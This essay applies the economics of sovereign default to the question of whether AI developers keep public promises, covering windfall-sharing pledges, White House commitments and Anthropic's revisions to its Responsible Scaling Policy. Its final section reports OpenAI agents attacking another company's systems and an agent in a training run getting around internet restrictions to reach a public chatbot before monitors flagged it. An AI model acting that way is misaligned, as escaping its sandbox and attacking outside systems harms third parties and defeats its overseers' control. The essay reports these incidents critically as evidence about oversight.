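In *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, Eaton and Gersovitz (1981) considered a country whose income alternates between good and bad years. The country borrows in a bad year, perhaps after a crop failure, and repays with interest in the next good year. Its people can gain from this even after paying the interest, because an extra dollar is worth more to them when they are poor.

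The temptation to default comes in a good year, when the repayment falls due. By defaulting, the government keeps the money. But lenders then exclude it forever, and it has to get through every later bad year without a loan. Write *G* for the country's income in a good year, *B* for its income in a bad year, *L* for the loan and *r* for the interest rate. Let *u* be the wellbeing people get from a given amount of spending, and *β* the weight the government puts on next year compared with this one. It repays only if

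*u*(*G*) − *u*(*G* − (1 + *r*)*L*) ≤ *β* × [*u*(*B* + *L*) − *u*(*B*)]

The left side is what people would gain this year if the government kept the money instead of repaying it. The right side is what a loan in the next bad year is worth to them, discounted because it is a year away. Including all later years gives the same condition, since each pair of years repeats the same gain and cost.

Lenders can safely lend up to the point where the two sides are equal. Suppose that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of spending, the interest rate is 5 percent and the government gives next year 80 percent as much weight as this year. If income alternates between 120 and 80, lenders can safely lend about 13, although the country would like to borrow 28. If income alternates between 130 and 70, the limit rises to about 33, because bad years are much worse and so losing access to loans hurts more. If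 income alternates between 110 and 90, lenders can't safely lend anything.

In this version of the theory, the country never defaults, but the possibility of default still keeps it from borrowing as much as it wants. Lenders can't solve this by charging defaulters a higher interest rate because, as Eaton and Gersovitz point out, a government that doesn't intend to pay the interest has no reason to care how high it is, and a new loan only increases the debt it can default on.

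The theory works only for a borrower that expects to borrow again. A government that plans to borrow for some years and never again will default as soon as it has to pay back more than it receives. Eaton and Gersovitz add that fast-growing countries may have less reason to repay, because they don't expect to need loans later. Panizza and colleagues describe why nobody would lend to such a country. If everyone knows that it will need no loans after 2040, it has no reason to repay in 2040, so nobody lends to it in 2039. It then has no reason to repay in 2039 either, so nobody lends to it in 2038, and so on back to the present.

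A developer looks more like the fast-growing country than the farming country with uneven harvests. It raises money to build something, and if it earns a windfall, it may never have to raise money again.

Governments also may not borrow for the reason the theory gives. If loans were mainly insurance against bad years, money from private lenders should arrive in bad years. Panizza and colleagues found that in 29 emerging economies between 1970 and 2006, it tended to arrive in good years. Fear of losing help in hard times is therefore unlikely to be the only reason these governments repay.

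### Why savings undo the threat

Eaton and Gersovitz saw that a country could prepare for bad years in other ways, such as holding reserves or building irrigation dams. They thought a defaulter would find it hard to save abroad, because its creditors might seize the money. In *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?*, Bulow and Rogoff (1989) concluded that if a defaulter can save safely, a reputation for repayment can't support any lending to small countries. Such lending must then depend on direct sanctions, which they modelled separately.

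For example, suppose a government borrows $10 billion in every bad year and repays $10.5 billion in every good one. One good year, it defaults and keeps the $10.5 billion. It spends $0.5 billion and deposits the other $10 billion abroad at 5 percent interest. In the bad year that follows, it withdraws $10.5 billion, which is $0.5 billion more than it would have borrowed. In the next good year, it has no debt to repay, so it deposits another $10 billion and again has $0.5 billion more to spend than if it were still repaying loans. By repeating this, the government is $0.5 billion better off every year and has the same protection against bad years.

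Actual incomes are less regular than this, so the general proof depends on choosing the right moment to default. Let *D* be the present value of the payments lenders expect from the government, minus any new loans they expect to make to it. *D* rises and falls with the country's fortunes, but it has a maximum, *M*. The government waits until *D* reaches *M* and then stops paying. From then on, it pays a new bank what it would have paid its old lenders, less about a year's interest on *M*. In return, the bank pays it more in bad times than in good ones, as the old lenders did.

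The government's balance at the new bank always equals *M* − *D*. If *M* is $105 billion and a poor harvest would have cut *D* to $75 billion, the government has $30 billion in the bank. Since *D* can't exceed *M*, the balance can't fall below zero, and the bank never has to trust the government to pay. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the government saves about $5 billion a year. The same argument works for any *M* above zero, so lenders who foresee it won't lend at all.

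A developer with a windfall could break its promise and finance itself more easily than a government could. If it owes the public $100 billion out of profits of $1 trillion and keeps the money, it can spend it on data centres that it would otherwise have asked investors to finance, without needing a bank to hold its savings. Bulow and Rogoff's government has to withhold a repayment to start saving, but the developer already has $900 billion that it never promised to anyone. If that covers its spending, the threat of exclusion from future finance stops deterring default before the first large payment is due.

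In the condition *sW* ≤ *P*, the penalty, *P*, includes the value of outside finance. A developer values outside finance most in its early years, when it owes nothing, and probably least when it owes the most.

### Developers' need for money in late 2026

Developers were still far from financing themselves in 2026. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to retain about $117 billion from its November IPO and a concurrent private share sale. It had contractual commitments of about $70.7 billion falling due in the 12 months from the end of September, and roughly $900 billion over a much longer period, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The money raised would cover about 20 months of commitments at the first year's rate, but only 13 percent of the $900 billion.

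The rest has to come from sales or from more outside finance. Anthropic orders computing capacity well before it expects to use it, so a sudden loss of finance could leave it with bills for equipment that wasn't yet earning anything. Exclusion from outside finance would therefore be a severe penalty.

Some of Anthropic's financiers could withhold money without waiting for a new share sale. Google had agreed to provide another $10 billion, subject to conditions. The chipmaker AMD had agreed to buy up to $2.5 billion more of Anthropic's stock as the delivery and use of AMD's chips reached certain milestones. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help it pay the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November. Zinner cautions that having such contractual rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

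But these companies have little reason to punish Anthropic for breaking a promise to the public. After the offering, Amazon owned about 14.6 percent of Anthropic's stock and Google about 13.4 percent. If Anthropic kept $10 billion it had promised to give away, the two companies would have a claim, as shareholders, on about $2.8 billion of it.

Investors might even take the default as good news, because it would suggest that management puts shareholders first. OpenAI's investors gained when the company dropped the cap on their returns, so they had no reason to withhold money over it.

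To make its promise to the public more credible, a developer could write it into its loan agreements, so that breaking the promise would let lenders demand their money back at once. Many loan contracts already have a similar clause that applies if the borrower defaults on other debt. But lenders could choose not to enforce the clause, and a developer with a windfall could repay them and still break its promise.

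It is hard to say how long developers will need outside money, partly because a profitable company can still be short of cash. A company that builds its own data centres spreads their cost over several years in its accounts. It could report profits of $1 trillion, spend $1.3 trillion on construction in the same year, and have to raise money just when it owed a windfall payment. A company that rents its computing power deducts most of that cost before it reports a profit, so a windfall would more likely leave it with spare cash. The threat of exclusion would therefore last longer for a developer that owned its data centres and was still expanding fast.

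The unravelling that stops lenders from financing a fast-growing country probably won't stop investors from financing a developer. Investors' shares pay off best if the developer eventually no longer needs their money, so they will fund it until then. Only the public's claim unravels, because the financing gives the public no share.

### Replies to the savings argument

Since 1989 economists have looked for conditions under which reputation supports lending after all. Bulow and Rogoff's defaulter has to trust its new bank. In *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter* (working paper 1995, journal version 2000), Kletzer and Wright considered what happens if it can't. In their model, one borrower with uncertain income deals with several lenders. Nobody can store anything from one year to the next, and no authority can enforce payment, so a bank that took the defaulter's deposit could keep it.

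If the borrower defaults in this world, lenders stop paying it until it accepts new terms that give the lender all the gains from the relationship. The borrower is then no better off than if it had been excluded forever. The lender gains from this punishment, so it has no reason to forgive the default early. Permanent exclusion, by contrast, hurts both sides, so they would be tempted to end it.

A new lender could still undermine the punishment by offering the defaulter better terms. Kletzer and Wright argue that the existing lenders would then win the borrower back with terms that made cheating the new lender worthwhile. The new lender foresees this and stays away. Kletzer and Wright call this principle "cheat a cheater" and cite evidence that late medieval Maghribi traders used it. Panizza and colleagues describe another model, in which banks share in profitable joint loans and exclude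 any bank that deals with a defaulter.

Real lenders may be less disciplined. Eaton and Gersovitz cite an account of the trouble the United States had enforcing a credit embargo against Chile in the early 1970s, after Chile rescheduled its debts without its creditors' agreement.

Kletzer and Wright's borrower keeps its promises because it has no safe way to save, but a developer does. It can buy government bonds, chips or buildings, and it can sue a bank that refuses to return its deposit. Kehoe and Cole (1994), in *The Role of Institutions in Reputation Models of Sovereign Debt*, found that reputation can support a lot of borrowing if bankers can default on what they owe a government, but not if bankers have to honour their contracts. A developer's bankers do have to honour theirs, because the courts would protect its savings even if they were too weak to make it pay the public.

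Low interest rates are another exception to Bulow and Rogoff's result, because their proof needs *D* to have a highest level. Suppose a government owes $100 billion at 2 percent interest while its economy grows by 3 percent a year. It can borrow another $3 billion, pay $2 billion in interest and keep $1 billion, while its debt stays the same size relative to the economy. If this can go on forever, the government never has to hand over more than it receives, and it would lose this yearly income by defaulting. Hellwig and Lorenzoni (2009), in *Bubbles and Self-Enforcing Debt*, showed that borrowers will repay without outside enforcement if interest rates are low enough. They also found that such debt is equivalent to a rational bubble, an asset that people value only because they expect others to buy it from them later.

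This reply barely applies to a windfall promise. The public doesn't lend the developer a little more each year to cover what the developer owes, so every payment is a net outflow. Low interest rates could give a developer a reason to keep servicing its bonds, but its bondholders have no claim to the public's share.

Uncertainty about the borrower's character may be more relevant. *Reputation and Sovereign Default* (Amador and Phelan, 2021) models a government that switches between two types, one that can't default and an opportunistic one that can, without lenders seeing which type it is. The government is also relatively impatient, so it is unlikely to save carefully for decades. An opportunistic government may keep paying for a while, because each payment makes lenders more confident that it is the type that can't default. And since the type can change, a past default doesn't have to ruin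 a country's credit forever.

The value of a good record depends on whether an opportunist would have behaved differently. Suppose people see a 50 percent chance that a developer will always keep its promise, and that an opportunistic developer would have a 20 percent chance of breaking it each year. Five years of payments should then raise their estimate to about 75 percent. But if the sums are so small that an opportunist would pay them too, the same record should leave the estimate at 50 percent.

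This is a problem for the Windfall Clause because its early payments are small. A developer with profits of 1 percent of world output would owe less than 1 percent of those profits. Almost any developer would pay that to protect its reputation, so its record would be weak evidence of what it would do when it owed a fifth of each additional dollar of profit. A change of chief executive or a takeover could also turn a reliable developer into an opportunistic one, and outsiders might find out only when it stopped paying.

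Panizza and colleagues mention a related model in which established parties take turns in power. Each party saves too little because it may soon lose office, but it wants the country to have good credit when it returns. The government therefore never builds up the savings that Bulow and Rogoff's strategy requires. A developer in a close race with its rivals might similarly be short of cash because it would put every dollar into computing power, though a windfall would probably end the shortage.

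Even where reputation helps, it may not help much. Gelpern and Panizza report results from a standard model fitted to realistic numbers, in which countries that default regain access to loans after an average of six and a half years. In this model, reputation alone has no effect on willingness to pay. If default also directly reduces the country's output, the country can sustain debt worth 53 percent of its quarterly output, and adding reputation raises this to 59 percent. The model describes a country rather than an AI developer, and the result depends on its assumptions, but it is a reason not to expect reputation to replace other penalties.

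### Defaults that lenders excuse

Lenders excuse some missed payments. In *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, Grossman and Van Huyck (1985) seek to explain three patterns in the history of sovereign default: governments mostly default in identifiably bad times, they usually pay part of what they owe, and they can often borrow again soon afterwards. They argue that both sides understand from the start that the government will pay less if things go badly. They distinguish this excusable default from repudiation, in which a government refuses to pay without such an excuse.

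In their model, a loan works partly as insurance that the lender pays out in advance. Suppose a government's income is 110 in four years out of five and 60 in the fifth, an average of 100. It borrows 38.1 and invests the money in safe assets at 5 percent interest, which gives it 40 a year later. If the year is good, it pays its lenders 50 and has 100 left to spend. If the year is bad, it pays nothing and again has 100. The lenders receive 40 on average, a return of 5 percent, so they accept not being repaid in bad years.

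Lenders need the government to pay 50 in good years, more than the 40 it would have owed on a plain loan. Grossman and Van Huyck find that the temptation to repudiate is greatest in those years. If the government is too impatient to resist it, lenders reduce the loan until the government is willing to make the good-year payment. In the model, governments sometimes default excusably but never repudiate, because lenders don't lend enough to make that worthwhile.

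The excuse that lenders most often accept is low income, and a windfall promise already allows for it, since a developer with ordinary profits owes little or nothing. Any further excuse would have to apply in a year of enormous profits. The developer might say that it needs the money to stay ahead of a dangerous rival, or that the public would benefit more if it spent the money on making AI safe. These could be good reasons, but a developer that simply preferred to keep the money could also give them every year.

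Excuses work in Grossman and Van Huyck's model because lenders can verify what happened. Eaton and Gersovitz similarly note that postponing repayment works only if lenders can tell bad luck from bad management, and finding out costs them money. A developer's finances could also be hard to judge. A company with very large profits and hundreds of billions of dollars of computing commitments could plausibly claim that it couldn't afford to pay, and the public would have trouble checking. It would help if the promise listed the acceptable excuses in advance and named an independent auditor to decide whether one applied. If the developer then stopped paying without the auditor's agreement, everyone could see that it had repudiated its promise.

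Excuses are a bigger problem for a promise to hold back unsafe systems. The obvious excuse is that a rival has already released something similar. Outsiders can check that, but it's harder to check whether holding back would still have made the world safer. If a developer allows itself this excuse, its rivals can use it too, and each release gives other companies a reason to release their own systems.

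### Which other relationships could suffer

Even if the need for future finance doesn't deter a developer with a windfall from defaulting, a default might still damage trust in its other dealings. Kehoe and Cole (1997), in *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt*, accept that a government with safe savings gets only temporary benefits from a good relationship with its bankers. But they argue that governments also depend on trust in dealings unrelated to debt, some of which bring lasting benefits. Because a default can damage these dealings too, reputation can support a large amount of borrowing.

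Panizza and colleagues describe a later version of the theory in which some governments are honest and always repay, others sometimes don't, and outsiders can't tell them apart. Workers judge how the government will treat them by how it treats its lenders. A government that defaults can use the money it saves in place of future loans, but it still loses the workers' trust.

This theory is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to punish a defaulter on someone else's behalf. Workers become more careful because they think they are at risk themselves. The public has no loan to withhold from a developer, and this caution could make up for that, but only under three conditions. The developer has to need the relationship even when it is rich. The other side has to rely on trust, because if a contract covered everything, the developer's character wouldn't matter. And the other side has to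 think that a developer that broke its promise to the public would also cheat them.

Staff have to trust the company on matters an employment contract can't fully settle, such as how it will use their work and how it will treat their shares in a later deal. A broken promise to the public would give them reason to doubt its word on both. But a rich company may be able to pay them enough to stay. Suppose it spends $50 billion a year on pay and has to raise that by half after the default. The raise would cost $25 billion, a quarter of the $100 billion it gains by not paying the public. Staff who own shares would also profit from the default. And if AI systems do most of the research by then, any departures may do little harm.

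Customers have contracts for price and service, but they often can't check what a developer does with the confidential information they send, or whether it gives them a weaker system than the one they paid for. A hospital might worry about this after seeing a developer break a well-known promise. It might equally conclude that the developer treats paying customers better than the public because its profits come from them. Even a worried hospital might keep buying if it couldn't find another supplier.

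A default could also worry investors because it suggests that the developer is short of money. Panizza and colleagues describe models in which a government's default reveals that its finances are worse than people had thought, and money leaves the country. If a developer reported profits of $1 trillion and then failed to pay $100 billion, some investors would wonder whether the profits were real. That doubt might lower its share price more than any sympathy for the public would. But investors would have this doubt only if the developer seemed unable to pay. A developer that openly said it could pay but had decided not to would reassure them.

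Breaking a promise to share gains seems most likely to damage a developer's other relationships through its dealings with governments. A developer's savings can't replace a government's permission to build power plants, sell abroad or run systems in hospitals and armies, and it will need such permission for as long as it operates. Governments also have to take a lot on trust. An army can test an AI system it relies on, but it can't be sure how the system will behave in a war, or whether the company will change it later. If a developer broke a public promise worth $100 billion a year, officials would have good reason to doubt its assurances about safety.

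Governments, though, may care little about whether a developer keeps its promises. Anthropic might have kept its Pentagon contracts if it had been more compliant. A government might be content with a developer that cheated the public but did what the government asked, particularly if the developer paid some of the money it kept in taxes. Breaking the promise would most damage the developer's standing with a government that had itself been promised a share, because that government would have first-hand experience of the developer breaking its word.

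## What broken promises have cost governments and AI companies

Economists disagree about whether the fear of losing its reputation can make a government repay. To test this, they have looked for borrowers that creditors could neither sue nor punish in any other way. Several American states were in that position in the 1840s.

### American states that nobody could sue

The states had borrowed heavily to build canals and railways and set up banks, and much of the money came from British investors. After a financial crisis and a long depression, eight states and the Territory of Florida stopped paying between 1841 and 1843. Foreign bondholders had almost no recourse. The Eleventh Amendment to the US Constitution bars foreigners from suing a state in federal court without its consent. Britain could hardly embargo Pennsylvania alone, and sending warships would have meant war with the whole United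 States.

William English (1996), in *Understanding the Costs of Sovereign Default*, found that most of these states repaid anyway, and concluded that they did so to keep their access to capital markets. Maryland, Pennsylvania, Indiana and Illinois were all paying again before the end of the decade. Mississippi and Florida repudiated their bonds outright and could not borrow abroad again before the Civil War. (Mississippi never did pay. In 1934 the Supreme Court refused to let the Principality of Monaco, which had acquired some of the bonds, sue for the money.)

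This is probably the closest sovereign case to a developer that has grown too powerful to be forced to keep its promises, and it is good evidence that reputation alone can sometimes secure payment. But it involves only nine borrowers, and those that repaid in full may have found it easier to borrow later because they were richer, rather than because they had repaid. They also still needed money, whereas a developer with a windfall may not. Illinois had a half-built canal that it could not finish without new loans.

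### What lenders charge after a default

In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), Michael Tomz looked for the same effect across three centuries of lending, starting in eighteenth-century Amsterdam. He found that lenders charged unfamiliar governments more until those governments had built a record of paying. Lenders also came to trust a government more if it kept paying through a depression, when others were defaulting, than if it paid when paying was easy.

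A windfall promise can't earn a developer that extra trust, because the developer owes nothing in hard times. But refusing to pay in a year of record profits is the kind of default that Tomz's lenders would have judged most harshly.

One of Tomz's cases is Argentina, which kept servicing its debt in the 1930s because its finance minister, Alberto Hueyo, insisted on it. Tomz thinks this improved Argentina's reputation. Jorgensen and Sachs (1989) studied the same period and found no systematic difference between defaulters and other countries when they returned to international markets in the 1950s. According to an article on the economics website VoxEU, neither study formally tested its conclusion.

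Studies of more recent defaults also disagree. Several find that lenders charge defaulters only a little more, or only for a short time. Cruces and Trebesch (2013), in *Sovereign Defaults: The Price of Haircuts*, suspected that lenders respond very differently to mild and severe defaults, which an average would not show. They collected all 180 debt restructurings between governments and foreign banks or bondholders from 1970 to 2010, in 68 countries. For each one, they calculated the "haircut", the share of their money that creditors lost. If creditors gave up bonds worth $100 and received new ones worth $63, the haircut was 37 percent, which was about the average.

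Governments that imposed larger haircuts on their creditors waited longer before they could borrow again and paid higher interest rates when they did. A haircut 22 percentage points larger was associated with an interest rate about 1.5 percentage points higher in the first year after the restructuring and about 0.7 percentage points higher in the fourth and fifth years.

Catão and Mano, in research first published in 2015, also found a large and lasting penalty, but it did not depend on the size of the haircut. They estimate that since 1970, defaulters have paid interest rates about 4 percentage points higher than their finances would otherwise warrant when they returned to the market, and about 2 points higher five years later.

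It is hard to say who is right, because a country that has just defaulted is usually in economic trouble. Lenders would charge it higher interest even if they didn't know about the default, and the estimates depend on how well each study accounts for this. Interest rates also leave out the most severe punishment, which is being unable to borrow at all, because a country with no lenders has no interest rate to record.

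Even the larger estimates look small next to a windfall promise. Suppose a developer has to refinance $450 billion of debt, which is half of Anthropic's roughly $900 billion of long-term commitments. On Catão and Mano's figures, a default would cost it about $18 billion in the first year and $9 billion in the fifth. If the relationship that Cruces and Trebesch found held up to a haircut of 100 percent, which is a very strong assumption, the cost would be about $31 billion in the first year. A developer that owed the public $100 billion a year would still gain by keeping the money.

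Both figures are probably too high for a developer, because breaking a promise to the public wouldn't reduce what it owes its lenders.

Default could harm a government more by slowing its economy than by raising its borrowing costs. Cross-country studies that VoxEU summarises find that growth falls by about two percentage points in the short term, and there is evidence that conflict between a government and its creditors makes the loss larger. A company has no close equivalent to a national economy, but it could grow more slowly if it lost customers or staff.

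### Colombia's reward for paying

Most research on sovereign default examines what defaulters lose. *On the Benefits of Repaying*, by Caselli, Faralli and colleagues, examines what a country gained by paying while its neighbours defaulted. Economists usually describe Colombia as the only large Latin American country that did not default in the 1980s. Its economy was not noticeably stronger than its neighbours', so it apparently had about the same ability to pay. Its officials kept paying because they believed a good reputation would bring large long-term benefits.

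To estimate what would have happened if Colombia had defaulted, Caselli and colleagues compared it with a weighted average of the neighbours that did. Colombia had higher growth and lower inflation than this average, and it avoided the sudden collapse in imports that its neighbours suffered when foreign money stopped arriving.

The long-term benefits did not appear. Caselli and colleagues looked at what happened when Russia defaulted in August 1998 and frightened investors away from emerging economies. Money flowing into the seven largest Latin American economies fell from $100 billion one year to $37 billion the next, and the extra interest the region's governments had to pay roughly tripled. Colombia's reputation for paying in bad times should have been most valuable then, but its borrowing costs seem to have risen even more than its neighbours'.

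One explanation is that a reputation belongs to a particular government and doesn't last long. Another is that investors knew Colombia's record was less clean than it looked. It had rescheduled its debts four times in the 1980s, on terms only slightly better for creditors than those its neighbours imposed. US government support allowed it to do this without a formal International Monetary Fund programme. If the second explanation is right, Colombia is a poor test of the value of a perfect record.

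Colombia's officials acted on a belief about reputation that turned out to be too optimistic. This may help reconcile the case with Eberhardt's *At Least Four Theories for Sovereign Default*, which compared four explanations of why developing and emerging countries defaulted or repaid between 1970 and 2015: reputation, punishment, domestic politics and defaults elsewhere. It found that reputation and defaults elsewhere mattered most, and that the evidence for punishment and politics was less convincing. Eberhardt was explaining what governments do, whereas the studies of interest rates measure what happens to them afterwards. A government can fear losing its reputation even if the loss would add little to its borrowing costs.

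A developer might also keep a promise because its managers overestimate the penalty for breaking it. But a company about to give away $100 billion a year would have a strong reason to estimate that penalty carefully, and it would know if other developers had already broken promises with little penalty.

One government's default can influence others. This is worrying for AI, where a handful of companies watch each other closely. If one drops a promise and faces no consequences, the others learn that they could probably do the same.

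### What companies disclosed about their White House commitments

No developer has yet owed a windfall payment, so most of the evidence on how AI companies treat their commitments comes from promises about safety. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting publicly on what the models could do, and protecting model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy of the model.

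In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the remaining cases. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple scored lowest with 13.

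The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none met all three criteria. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but only 17 percent fits the company scores it describes.)

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found too little public evidence from the company itself, not necessarily that the company broke a promise. Except on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence, and describing their security in detail may help thieves. Some zeros went to companies that largely don't develop models and so have few weights to protect.

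Other scores are probably too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other actions worked against it. Meta, for example, earned a point on child protection for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

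The differences between criteria are more informative than the average. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which also advertises the models. Only Anthropic showed that it had a programme for detecting insider threats, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements to share non-public information with the US government. These results are consistent with companies mostly keeping the promises that benefit them, but they would look the same if companies also kept the others without disclosing it.

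Breaking a promise can hardly damage a company's reputation if nobody can tell that the promise was broken. Bondholders know on the due date whether they have been paid, but the White House commitments had no due dates, monitoring or penalties. The first comprehensive scoring of companies' compliance came two years after the first companies signed.

### The promise to pause and its removal

Anthropic made a more specific promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy set out levels of capability at which a model could become dangerous and the safeguards each level would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that 11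 other companies later adopted similar frameworks and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on them.

The promise always had an exception, which became broader over time. The 2023 version said that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

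Anthropic also adjusted the policy where it had trouble complying. Anthropic's (2026) review of the first year lists several lapses, including a round of safety tests that finished three days after the three-month deadline. The company judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, about a week before it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" protections, it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers those protections had to stop. There was a technical case for each change, but the changes also show how easily a company that writes its own obligations can revise them to match what it can do.

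On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem: if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

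Williams and Freund describe another reason Anthropic gave for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. This was already a real problem two weeks before the change, when Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the next threshold for automating AI research. The company added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

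The new policy kept the safeguards that already existed and moved the most demanding future ones, such as security against theft by hostile states, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations involving what it calls highly capable models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
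- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

These conditions do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says unilateral restraint would be futile in that situation, which may also be the most likely one. Anthropic itself decides whether either condition applies.

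In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it says are "not hard commitments". It then revised the policy four more times by July. Some changes strengthened oversight, such as giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's mission, the power to approve outside reviewers. But another reduced the staff entitled to see a fully unredacted Risk Report from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also says the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which commits it to very little.

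Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept the promise and used the exit, or openly dropped the promise. They prefer the last option, because a company that relied on the exit would have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without being as transparent, and they note that Anthropic still mostly assesses its own work.

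Critics reply that this is too lenient on Anthropic. The promise helped the company attract supporters and employees, and Williams and Freund acknowledge that Anthropic let many of them believe it was binding. Some critics accept that the company was right to announce the change before it had to pause, but still think it should face consequences for making a promise it couldn't keep. If developers can withdraw such promises without consequences, outsiders have no reason to rely on the next one.

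### Default, excuse or renegotiation

By its own account, Anthropic had not yet faced a situation in which it would have had to pause while others moved ahead, and its existing safeguards stayed in place. In that sense it did not default, because no pause was due. But it also judged for itself whether its models had crossed a threshold, and it admitted that this was becoming difficult to judge.

Anthropic's change could be called an excusable default because its policy had included an exit since 2024 in case competitors were careless. In Grossman and Van Huyck's theory, lenders excuse non-payment if both sides understood the excuse from the start and can check that it applies. Anthropic's justification only partly meets that standard. The company predicted that a competitor was likely to pass a threshold without safeguards, and changed the policy in advance. It did not invoke the exit by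 naming a competitor that had already done so, which outsiders could have tried to verify.

The change also wasn't a renegotiation in the ordinary sense, because the people the promise was meant to protect neither agreed to it nor had a vote. Under the policy's own rules, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the RSP propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

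It most resembles a government announcing, before a bond falls due, that it is replacing the bond with one that pays less and comes with better financial reports. Rating agencies usually count such an exchange as a default if creditors accept it only to avoid something worse. Economists would also want to know the haircut, meaning how much value the creditors lost. Here the loss fell entirely on future safeguards, and it could be large or zero, depending on whether Anthropic would ever have paused.

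### What Anthropic lost by dropping the promise

Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic. Three months after the change, they valued it at $965 billion, and in November they invested more than $100 billion.

This does not show that the change cost Anthropic nothing, or that it made the company more valuable. Anthropic was growing very fast. By September it had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion (Karpf 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). If growth had doubled the company's value and the broken promise had reduced that doubled value by 5 percent, the valuation would still have risen by 90 percent. Anthropic's shares did not trade publicly in February, so there is no daily price with which to measure investors' reaction to the news.

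Anthropic's clearest loss was support among people who care about AI safety. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that several prominent figures in the field had turned against the company by the time of its IPO. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September over safety concerns and later spoke at a protest of more than 100 people outside Anthropic's headquarters. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

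These people had been allies, early recruits and a source of credibility, so their departure hurt Anthropic. But it is hard to attribute to the RSP, because most of the anger that Nolan describes was about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful ones. Anthropic could also evidently still hire, since it had grown to more than 5,000 employees. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that reputation matters a lot in hiring. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of the company's recruits chose it for some responsible practice, and that rivals often copied the practice once they heard this. A good test would be whether more candidates turned Anthropic down after February, but only the company has the hiring records.

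Anthropic probably broke no law by removing the pause from the RSP. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but developers write their own frameworks and may change them. Anthropic also keeps a separate document for its legal obligations. Williams and Freund thought regulators might have stepped in if Anthropic had released a model in open breach of the old promise, a risk it reduced by changing the promise first. The US government punished Anthropic severely in 2026, but for refusing to lift its limits on military use.

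### Pauses and delays in 2026

The best evidence that developers will sometimes hold back at their own expense comes from the same year, when OpenAI twice stopped some of its most advanced work. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, after its AI agents had attacked another company's systems in July. It stopped again in September, when an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the second pause covered training, evaluation and any use of OpenAI's most capable models with tools.

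*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, adds that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes of the escape and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI abandoned that training run and planned to start a new one with more safeguards. ChatGPT and its other public services kept running throughout. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1.

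Pausing training of its best models for eleven days is expensive for a company in a close race, because costly computers stand idle or do less valuable work. But OpenAI had strong self-interested reasons to stop. Another escape could have damaged other people's systems and exposed the company to lawsuits, and state officials were already taking an interest in the first one. OpenAI also lost no sales while it waited. The pauses show that OpenAI will stop when continuing looks dangerous to itself, but a promise is needed most when the danger falls on other people.

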